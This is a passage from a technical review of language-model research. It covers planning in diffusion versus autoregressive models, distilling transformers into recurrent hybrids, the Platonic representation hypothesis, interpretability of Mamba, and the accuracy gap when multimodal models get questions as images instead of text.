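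They caution that the released models differ in size, training and method of generation, so they don't treat the results as a causal comparison. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma are the closest pair, but DiffusionGemma was trained further to make it a diffusion model. The star-graph experiments are much better evidence about the effect of generation order, although they involve a much simpler task.

### Plans from another model

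If diffusion models were generally better at planning, they should gain less from a plan written by someone else. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, tested this with two models of about the same size, LLaDA-8B and the autoregressive Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable autoregressive model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, and St Sauver added it to the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent:

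| Test | LLaDA alone | LLaDA with plan | Llama alone | Llama with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

With a plan, LLaDA, a diffusion model, gained 11.6 points on GSM8K, while Llama, an autoregressive model, gained 5.7. St Sauver suggests that a diffusion model has trouble coordinating the parts of a long solution because it works on them all at once, and that a plan gives every part something fixed to follow. An autoregressive model already builds each step on the last.

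LLaDA also started from a lower score, which left it more room to improve. To check whether this explained its larger gain, St Sauver tested a heavily quantized Llama that scored 73.2 percent alone. It gained 7.1 points, less than LLaDA's 11.6. However, the table uses the style of plan that worked best for LLaDA on each test, which may exaggerate its advantage.

The Countdown results are harder to reconcile with the idea that diffusion models plan better. LLaDA and Llama solved the same share of the 256 puzzles without a plan, and both gained 12.1 points with one. The exact match is partly luck, because LLaDA's score without a plan varied by about a point between random seeds. But LLaDA showed no sign of the large advantage that Trainin and colleagues found for other diffusion models on Countdown.

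The plan's content mattered a lot. A plan with the wrong strategy lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 16.3 points, while one with the right strategy but altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. Plans written by Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score slightly, and LLaDA's own plans made no significant difference. On small Sudokus, even Sonnet's plans hardly helped, probably because a short text can't describe the constraints on every cell.

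Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025), in *Planner and Executor*, paired autoregressive models with diffusion models on mathematics and science questions, with one model planning and the other writing the answer. The pairs usually did better when the autoregressive model planned. On an easy mathematics test, for example, Llama-3.2-3B and LLaDA scored 73.0 percent when Llama planned and 53.5 percent when LLaDA did. They suspect that the diffusion models' plans were too poorly worded for the other model to follow.

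### Prompts, decoding methods and chips

Small differences between diffusion results are hard to interpret because the scores depend heavily on the test set-up. *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that published GSM8K scores for LLaDA-8B differ by up to 9 points, even with the same generation settings and decoding method (the rule for choosing which masks to fill in).

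LLaDA's GSM8K score ranged from 68.2 to 78.5 percent across eight prompts with the same meaning but different wording, a spread almost as large as the gain from Sonnet's plans. The ranking of decoding methods also changed with the prompt. Elastic-Cache, a fast method, beat the standard method by 0.5 points with one prompt and lost by 0.8 with another.

Filling in several tokens at once makes a model more sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Across eight almost identical prompts, the score of the autoregressive Qwen3-8B varied by 0.9 points. LLaDA's score varied by 1.1 points when it filled in one token per pass and by 3.8 points when it filled in four.

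The chip can also change which method comes out ahead. These are LLaDA's GSM8K scores for one of the prompts in BF16:

| Chip | One token per pass | All tokens above 80 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L40 | 78.17 | 77.63 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 77.94 | 77.41 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 77.79 | 77.94 |
| NVIDIA Pro 6000 | 77.41 | 77.94 |

The slower method scored higher on the first two chips and lower on the other two. The two methods differed by at most seven of the 1,319 problems, so they were practically tied on this prompt. On the other seven prompts, the slower method scored higher on every chip. The largest gap between two chips with the same prompt and method was 1.59 points, and in FP32 the L40 and A100 gave identical scores on all eight prompts.

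Rounding therefore can't explain 50-point gaps on Countdown or Sudoku. But to show that one decoding method beats another by a point or two, researchers need to test several prompts and, ideally, use FP32 or a single type of chip.

### Working backward in a chain of thought

An autoregressive model can write intermediate steps before its final answer. On the star graph above, it could first write 6, 8, 1, 7, which takes only simple lookups, and then copy the path in the right order. On Countdown, it could try a combination, check it against the target, and start again if it misses. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that such steps can make hard problems learnable. Their models failed at a version of the task that didn't let them write the backward path first.

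This is a strong reply to the claim that autoregressive models can't plan, although a model has to learn to use its chain of thought in this way. Ordinary diffusion models can be less flexible because their usual decoding method never changes a token after filling it in. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly revises a complete draft. The model beat four diffusion models of the same size on Countdown, as well as fine-tuned LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights, which suggests that being able to revise is useful in itself.

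In the comparison by Trainin and colleagues, DiffusionGemma beat two fairly recent autoregressive models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on Countdown and Sudoku. But the test may have allowed few tokens for reasoning. Dream's answers could have at most 32 tokens on Countdown and 24 on Sudoku, barely enough for a solution. If the autoregressive models had similar limits, they couldn't have tried several combinations. The results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning models that can write thousands of tokens.

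Long reasoning still scores higher on difficult mathematics, but it uses far more tokens. *Latent-DARM* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) connected LLaDA directly to Llama-3.2-3B, passing on LLaDA's internal numbers instead of a written plan. The pair scored 54.0 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test, using a 64-token plan and an answer of about six tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored 61.5 percent but wrote about 3,070 tokens per question.

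Llama alone scored 36.5 percent, but the improvement isn't necessarily due to LLaDA's planning. Berrayana and colleagues trained the connection between the two models, along with small sets of weights added to Llama, on 35,000 questions from the same families of tests. The pair also scored only 36.0 percent when the plan was twice as long.

### Separating order from training

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of order in Sudoku by keeping a diffusion model's weights fixed and changing only the order in which it filled in the masked cells. Choosing the next cell according to the model's predictions raised accuracy from less than 7 percent to about 90 percent. With this method, the model outperformed autoregressive models that had seven times as many weights and had been shown a good order during training. The best order differs from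 puzzle to puzzle, and filling in a cell that has only one possible digit makes its neighbours easier to solve.

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on mathematics and code when it compared free order with strict left-to-right order in three diffusion models. Free order was often as good or better on a single attempt, but left-to-right order solved more problems when the models had many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, LLaDA solved 35 problems only in left-to-right order and one only in free order.

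Ni and colleagues think that writing in any order lets a model put off important decisions. The model tends to skip words such as "therefore" and "since", where the reasoning could go in several directions, and fill in easier words further on. By the time it returns to the skipped word, the later text has settled the direction. A model writing from left to right has to choose each word when it reaches it, so repeated attempts explore more lines of reasoning.

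Training can change planning scores just as much. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ways of training LLaDA-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. One existing method raised the model's scores from 16.8 to 70.7 percent on Countdown and from 27.7 to 94.0 percent on Sudoku. As a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B could already write in any order before this training, but that ability alone had not made it good at either puzzle.

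Similar training also seems to narrow the gap between the two kinds of model. In *LaDiR* (2025), a third method beat LLaMA 8B by more than 25 percent and LLaDA by more than 20 percent after both had been similarly fine-tuned on Countdown, which suggests that the two fine-tuned models were fairly close.

The order of generation mainly affects how easily a model finds an answer when it must answer immediately. Departing from left-to-right order helps most when the later parts of the answer are easier to work out than the earlier ones, as in a star graph. The training objective has more influence on whether a model learns to look ahead, because an autoregressive model can do so if its training prevents it from relying on a shortcut. Tests of whether an autoregressive model can plan should therefore also include cases where it has enough room to work backward before it answers.

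## Can a trained ability be moved from one architecture to another?

Engineers can replace most of a trained transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones and recover much of its ability with a little extra training. Scores on short common-sense tests usually stay close to the original model's. The new models have retained exact recall from long inputs only when they kept some attention, and their performance drops more on difficult mathematics than on easy mathematics.

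### Converting a transformer step by step

The usual method is distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained one (the teacher). The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student learns more from each position than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next.

In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) converted two 36-layer transformers, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, into hybrids. They kept attention in every fourth layer and replaced it with Gated DeltaNet in the other 27. Each hybrid inherited all its other parts from the original model. The new layers started with the query, key, value and output weights of the attention layers they replaced. Only parts with no counterpart in a transformer, such as the gates that control forgetting, started from default values.

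Training then had three stages. The first used 100 million tokens to train each new layer separately to copy the old layer's output, by reducing the average squared difference between the two. All other weights stayed fixed. After this stage, the model wrote text that was coherent but inaccurate and mostly unrelated to the prompt.

In the second stage, the whole student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on about 900 million tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The training reduced a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

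*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for each token and *q* is the student's. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08. It is zero when the probabilities match.

So far the student had been trained only to continue text from a fixed collection. When it generates its own text, a mistake enters its recurrent memory and affects every later token, and students trained this way often fell into repetition. In the third stage, the student therefore generated 2 billion tokens, and the teacher provided its probabilities at every step. Training now reduced *D*(*q* ‖ *p*), which mainly penalizes tokens to which the student assigns high probability and the teacher assigns low probability. Answers were limited to 512 tokens at first, and the limit doubled whenever progress stalled, up to about 32,000.

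The whole conversion took about 3 billion tokens, or 0.008 percent of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3, and ran on three or four GPUs. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conversion that skipped the third stage and needed 2.3 billion tokens. It lists earlier methods that used between 7 and 400 billion.

### Which scores survived

These are the scores of both models before and after conversion, in percent. In the retrieval test, the model has to find one or more items hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of text.

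| Test | Qwen3-4B | Converted | MiMo-7B-RL | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, average | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic (altered GSM8K problems) | 83.2 | 65.9 | 71.6 | 65.7 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| MMLU | 70.1 | 57.2 | 57.2 | 54.6 |
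| HellaSwag | 68.5 | 58.5 | 64.9 | 59.9 |

The students retained all of their retrieval ability, but the third stage included artificial retrieval exercises of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, so they had been trained on this kind of task. Both models lost only 3 or 4 points on MATH-500 but about 20 on AIME 2025. The AIME scores are uncertain by several points, since another table in the same paper gives the converted Qwen3 35.0 instead of 40.4. The AIME scores were still rising near the end of training, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

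The third stage made a large difference to reasoning. After 400 million tokens of third-stage training, the converted Qwen3 scored 33.3 percent on AIME 2024. A copy trained on the same number of tokens of fixed text scored 17.1 percent, and a copy trained on answers written by the teacher scored 17.5 percent.

The 13-point loss on MMLU is surprising, because hybrids trained from scratch do as well as transformers on that test. The conversion is therefore a more likely cause than the recurrent layers. When Chen and colleagues converted the same Qwen3-4B, their student kept 94 percent of the teacher's average on six common-sense and knowledge tests, compared with 87 percent here, but only 58 percent of the teacher's retrieval score. Which abilities survive conversion seems to depend partly on what the student is trained on.

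Conversions that keep no attention show the most uneven losses. Raje and colleagues found that a fully recurrent version of Qwen2.5-7B kept 97 percent of its teacher's average on the same six tests but scored 0.1 percent on retrieval, where the teacher scored 100. The test set-up may have exaggerated the retrieval loss. When Chen and colleagues applied the same conversion method to Qwen3-1.7B, the recurrent model found 64.1 percent of the hidden items in 8,000 tokens, but only 2 percent in 32,000 tokens and none in 64,000, while the teacher was still above 99 percent.

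### Ten attention heads

A converted model may need very few attention heads to keep its recall. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) switched off each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the heads whose removal hurt performance most, replaced the others with recurrent ones, and trained the resulting hybrid by distillation.

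| Heads kept | Knowledge tests, share of teacher's average | Retrieval-heavy tests, share of teacher's average | Looking up a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% | 99.3% |

The important heads retrieve information in two steps. Suppose the input is a price list that includes the line "scallops: 50". At the end of that line, a gather head collects the word and the number. When the question is about scallops, an aggregate head compares the line endings, finds the right one and passes on the 50.

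Models also use this mechanism on multiple-choice tests, because they have to match their answer to a letter in the prompt. Some of the drop in MMLU score after conversion may therefore come from failing to look up the right letter rather than from lost knowledge. Keeping ten heads raised the score from 39.2 to 42.1 percent, but the teacher scored 46.0 percent, so retrieval probably isn't the only cause.

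In these hybrids, recall has stayed in the surviving attention rather than moving to the new architecture, and it can still be lost. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) found that further training on chains of thought can badly damage recall in converted hybrids that had been good at it, and attributed this to the training examples, which mostly reward attention to nearby text. Chen and colleagues warn that conversion on ordinary web text may also weaken a model's instruction following and alignment, so a converted model needs new safety tests.

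### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Conversion works partly because so much of the model stays the same. In the converted Qwen3, the recurrent layers hold only 1.14 billion of the 4.55 billion weights, and many of those began as copies of the original model's weights. The conversion's success doesn't show that an ability could move between two models with nothing in common.

A more general reason to expect transfer would be that separately trained models learn to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that their representations become more alike as the models become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and text are different shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either will recover the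 same structure.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different models may come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The paper also proves that certain models would converge in an idealized world where each event has exactly one picture and one description.

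Inside a model, each picture or sentence becomes a long list of numbers. Two models' lists can't be compared directly, but one can check whether the models place the same items close together. For each item *i*, the measure takes the *k* nearest neighbours in model A and in model B and calculates the share they have in common:

*s*ᵢ = |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

The overall score is the average over all items. For example, take captioned pictures of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a sled and a bus, with *k* = 2. A vision model might place the dog nearest to the wolf and the cat, which look like it. A language model reading the captions might place it nearest to the cat and the sled, because people often mention dogs with cats and with sleds. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the dog scores 0.5. If the other four items score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the overall score is 0.7. Chance alone would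 give 0.5 here, because each model picks two of only four possible neighbours.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, with *k* = 10. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although the language models had learned only from text. The highest scores were about 0.16, 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

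### Later tests and criticisms

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One widely used measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once, and it gives even unrelated models a higher score when they represent each item with a longer list of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

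To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures and calculated the score again many times. If *τ* is the level that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. A raw score of 0.40 with a *τ* of 0.30 becomes 0.14. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

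The agreement on neighbours may be rather coarse, however. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections, where the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision model but a caption about the same make in a language model. The agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable only when *k* grew with the collection. Agreement had increased as language models improved, but this trend levelled off in recent models.

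Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness. With *k* fixed at 10, using a larger collection means testing agreement over shorter distances, so the score should fall somewhat. They also found that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider agreement on the overall arrangement an open question.

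*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes shared relations between items from shared distances. Its evidence that models agree across the whole collection comes from comparing the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one.

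So far, the evidence for agreement between models is stronger for broad categories, such as cars and dogs, than for finer detail. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations don't by themselves establish that models have captured a single underlying reality, so even complete agreement wouldn't settle that philosophical claim. Most of these tests compare vision models with language models, so they are only indirect evidence about a change of architecture.

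### Looking for the same mechanism in Mamba

Researchers have also compared transformers directly with Mamba, often using sparse autoencoders. These small networks break a model's internal values into features, ideally with one recognizable meaning each. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found that most features were similar in the two architectures. Both also had a similar induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. However, Mamba wrote information about a token into its memory one position late.

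*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found the gather-and-aggregate mechanism in recurrent models too, though the pattern was smoother and less distinct. Training can therefore lead both architectures to the same general strategy, even if recurrent models carry it out less precisely.

Two studies from 2026 reached different results on how similar state space models and transformers are. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) found no sign of a systematic difference between the features of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, a small transformer, on 10 million tokens. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the similarity between the two architectures was 0.78 for their internal values but only 0.23 for their functions, and that only 5 percent of features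 could be transferred. The two results may be compatible, since features can respond to the same text and still have different effects on the output. Nagaraj's models are also very small, so the result may not hold for large ones.

Some tools needed changes before they worked on Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can read off how much weight each token gives to every earlier one, but Mamba never calculates such weights. It updates a memory *h* and reads from it:

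*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

Starting from an empty memory and substituting the first equation into the second gives, for the third token,

*y*₃ = *C*₃*B*₃*x*₃ + *C*₃*A*₃*B*₂*x*₂ + *C*₃*A*₃*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁

The factor in front of each *x* acts as an attention weight. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) credits this reformulation to Ali and colleagues (2024) and notes that one Mamba layer yields many more tables of these weights than a transformer layer, because each channel has its own. Bick and colleagues' conversion method uses the same idea, first training each recurrent layer to imitate the teacher's table of attention weights.

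Relevance propagation works backward from an output to estimate how much each input contributed. Applying it to Mamba required new rules for the activation function, selective memory and gates. The activation function is *x* × σ(*x*), and the rule described in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) treats σ(*x*) as a fixed number when working backward, so the function becomes a simple multiplication. These rules involve approximations, so a difference between the method's explanations of two architectures could come from the method itself rather than the models.

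### Similar representations, different abilities

Two models that represent a question identically can still give different answers if their final layers differ. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) cite a 2025 proof by Braun and colleagues that similarity of representation and similarity of function can be completely unrelated, and test how far the two diverge in practice.

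In one study, researchers gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families and compared the models' internal values using CKA. The average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a simple classifier could predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. The models seem to represent the problems in similar ways and then process them differently. Some of the drop may instead occur because the last layers prepare tokens from each model's own vocabulary.

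The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, scoring 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer correct ways to do a calculation. These smaller gaps are weak evidence, because each group had only about 200 problems, and Gröger and colleagues had shown that CKA is unreliable when there are few items and each is represented by a long list of numbers. Models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained models scored 0.612, so a high score needn't reflect anything the models have learned.

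Usama and Chang also checked whether the models used the information they shared. A classifier trained on one model's internal values predicted whether another model would be right 66 percent of the time, barely better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the shared information changed at most 5.5 percent of the answers. All these models were transformers, so the results don't show what further effect a change of architecture would have.

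Bick and colleagues' conversion is a clearer test of architecture. Their student with no attention heads had learned to copy its teacher's internal values and token probabilities, and it matched the teacher on knowledge tests. Yet it looked up the right value only 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent for the teacher. It is therefore reasonable to expect two models with similar representations to know similar things, but a tester who needs exact recall or long reasoning from the second model has to measure those abilities directly.

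## Does a model reason as well from images as from text?

Most models do somewhat worse when the same content is presented as an image instead of text. The loss ranges from nothing to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the model and what the image contains. The best closed models of early 2026 lose almost nothing when a question is shown as a picture of its text, and about 4 to 9 points when pictures of things replace some of the words. Losses on diagrams and sheet music have been much larger, although the available figures are for models from 2025 or earlier.

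### How an image joins the text

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. In most open models, a separate network called the visual encoder first cuts an image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A small component called the projector then converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for text tokens. If each visual token covers 28 × 28 pixels, an image of 1280 × 720 pixels becomes about 1,200 tokens, regardless of how much text it contains.

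Visual tokens take their place in the same sequence as the text. Replacing the word *t*ᵢ with a picture changes the input from

*t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₊₁, …, *t*ₙ

to

*t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, *t*ᵢ₊₁, …, *t*ₙ

where each *v* is a visual token. The same layers then process the whole sequence. A typed word always enters the model as the same numbers, but the numbers for a picture change with the font, the size or the lighting, so the model has more work to do to recover the meaning.

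Researchers give models the same content as text and as images in three main ways. They can print the text as a picture, which the model has to read. They can replace words such as "card" with pictures of the objects, which the model has to recognize. Or they can use material that already exists in both forms, such as a chess position, which players can write as a string of letters and digits or draw as a board. The difference between a model's scores on the text and image versions is called the modality gap.

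### Questions printed as images

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven benchmarks in five input modes. In three modes, the model received everything as typed text, everything as an image, or a typed instruction with the rest as an image. In the fourth, it had to transcribe the image and then solve the problem in a single answer. In the fifth, it transcribed the image in one pass and solved the problem in a second, using its own transcript as typed text.

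The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. In the last column, the image also contained a request to think step by step.

| Model | Typed | Image | Two passes | Image with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
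| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 40.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

Five of the seven models did about as well with images as with text, or slightly better. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower with images and InternVL3-8B scored 35 points lower, but both recovered fully when they worked from their own transcripts of the images, so they could read the problems. GPT-5.2 did much worse with its own transcripts than with the original images, so transcribing can also lower scores.

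Some of these scores are poor measures of mathematical ability. Pixtral solved only 3.8 percent of the typed problems, but 73.2 percent when the problems were in images that included an instruction to think step by step. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9 percent when everything was in the image, but 4.5 percent when the instruction was typed and the problem was in the image. The instruction was to put only the final answer between two tags, which a model could interpret as a request for an answer without any working.

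On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, six of the seven models did worse with images. InternVL3-8B lost 26 points, but none of the others lost more than 7.4.

Changing the font or colours of the text also affected accuracy, by up to 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Yet when Sun and colleagues asked two models to transcribe text in that font, the models got only 0.9 to 6.1 percent of the words wrong. Most models kept their accuracy when the image shrank to half its width and height, but their accuracy fell quickly at smaller sizes.

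Real documents gave different results. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, all five models in the main comparison did better with images of the pages than with the typed text, by 10 to 34 points. Sun and colleagues think this is because models see many real documents in training. That explanation fits InternVL3-8B, which scored 44.0 percent with typed text, 44.6 with artificial images of the text and 54.4 with images of the real pages. But GPT-5.2 scored 51.9, 70.9 and 77.3 percent on the same three versions, so most of its gain didn't depend on real pages, and something about the typed version may have lowered its score.

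Five of six models did worse with screenshots of Wikipedia pages than with typed passages. However, the wording sometimes differed between the two, so this was not a fair test of whether images themselves made the models do worse.

### Why the models wrote less

Models often left out their working when the problem was in an image, and most wrote 8.6 to 85 times less than for typed text. In one GSM8K problem, a hiker covers 4 miles of a 12-mile trail in the first hour and 2 in the second, and the model has to find how fast the hiker must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall. When the problem was typed, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that the whole trail should take three hours, which left one hour for the last 6 miles. When it was in an image, the model wrote only "12", although the correct answer is 6 miles per hour.

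Sun and colleagues conclude that models do worse on images than on text mainly because they tend not to reason through the problem, rather than because they can't read it. In support of this, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step raised its score on images from 30.7 to 87.0 percent.

InternVL3-8B doesn't fit this explanation. It wrote slightly more for GSM8K images than for typed problems, 142 words on average against 131, but still scored 35 points lower on the images. On MMLU it wrote 122 words for images and 5 for text, often because it copied out the question first. Calculation errors made up a larger share of the mistakes with images, but this difference disappeared in a statistical test of comparable cases. Sun and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause.

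They addressed this by training each model on its own reasoning. They had the model solve typed problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it to write the same solutions when it saw the problems as images. After two hours of training on one GPU with about 7,000 examples, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K images rose to 92.7 percent, close to its 94.1 percent on typed problems. The training left the visual encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have provided enough information to solve most of the problems.

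The gap between text and image scores can shrink mainly because a model gets worse at text. After the same model trained on MMLU, its gap on that test fell from 7.4 points to 0.5. Its score on typed questions dropped from 78.4 to 72.2 percent, while its score on images rose by less than a point.

### Reading a question without following it

A model may also correctly read a question printed in an image but fail to treat it as the task. In *When Prompts Become Pixels*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions about a picture, such as a chart or a geometry figure. They printed each question in a white panel above the picture and typed only "Help me solve the problem". All six models did worse on all four tests, by 17.8 points on average. The new layout did not cause the drop, because the main model's scores changed by about a point at most when the researchers added a blank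 panel or printed the question while keeping the typed version.

The main model transcribed 87.6 percent of the printed questions perfectly but answered only 48.4 percent correctly. The image format doesn't account for the whole gap, because the model would have got some of the questions wrong in any form. Stronger evidence that the format matters is that adding the model's own transcript as typed text raised its accuracy by 7.7 points, although the transcript contained nothing it couldn't already read in the image. Wang and colleagues conclude that printed words influence the answer less than typed words do.

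In both sizes of Qwen3-VL, the version trained to reason at length lost more accuracy than the ordinary one when questions moved from typed text into the image. On a test of visual mathematics, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B fell 27.4 points from 60.0 percent, while the ordinary version fell 16.8 points from 51.6 percent. Long reasoning is therefore not enough to prevent the loss, but it doesn't always make the loss larger. DeepEyes-7B, another reasoning model, had the smallest average loss of the six models, though it answered only 26.6 percent of the typed mathematics questions correctly, so its score on that test had less room to fall.

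Training also helped when Wang and colleagues taught the ordinary version to represent a printed question in much the same way as a typed one. It averaged 66.3 percent on printed questions, compared with 58.0 percent after standard training with the same amount of compute, and did slightly better on typed questions.

### Words replaced by pictures of things

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of what they describe. A language model picked out words and phrases that a picture could show, and an image generator drew them. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

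All 42 models scored lower with images than with text, by an average of 19.6 points (range 4.2 to 47.4). Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Many of the reasoning models are also newer and stronger in other ways, but the difference remains between two versions of the same model. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 21.1 points, and its reasoning version lost 12.0.

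Hua and colleagues ran two further tests on nine models. In one, they kept the original text and added blank white images of the same size, to check whether the extra visual tokens were a distraction. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score for every model. In the other, they replaced each word with a picture of the printed word instead of the thing it describes. Scores are in percent:

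| Model | Typed words | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning version | 88.9 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
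| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

For seven of the nine models, most of the loss came when pictures of things replaced printed words. These models lost at most 7 points from having to read the printed words. The other two lost nearly everything at the reading step.

The pictures may account for some of the loss in the best models. Two people asked to match 213 of them to the right word from four options were correct 92 and 89 percent of the time. If one picture in ten is unclear, a question with 4.6 pictures has about a 38 percent chance of including at least one unclear picture. On a smaller set of questions, models scored 4.6 points lower with photographs found by a search than with generated pictures, probably because the photographs contained more irrelevant detail.

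The gap isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. On 73 GSM8K problems with pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.1 points and Qwen3-VL-4B lost 32.9.

Newer models often have smaller gaps. The gap fell from 22.0 points in GPT-4o to 8.5 in GPT-5.2, and from 47.4 in InternVL2-8B to 27.6 in InternVL3-8B. Similar-sized Qwen models showed no steady improvement. The newest closed models in the comparison, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, so the gap may be smaller in the models that have replaced them.

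### Does the choice of questions inflate the gap?

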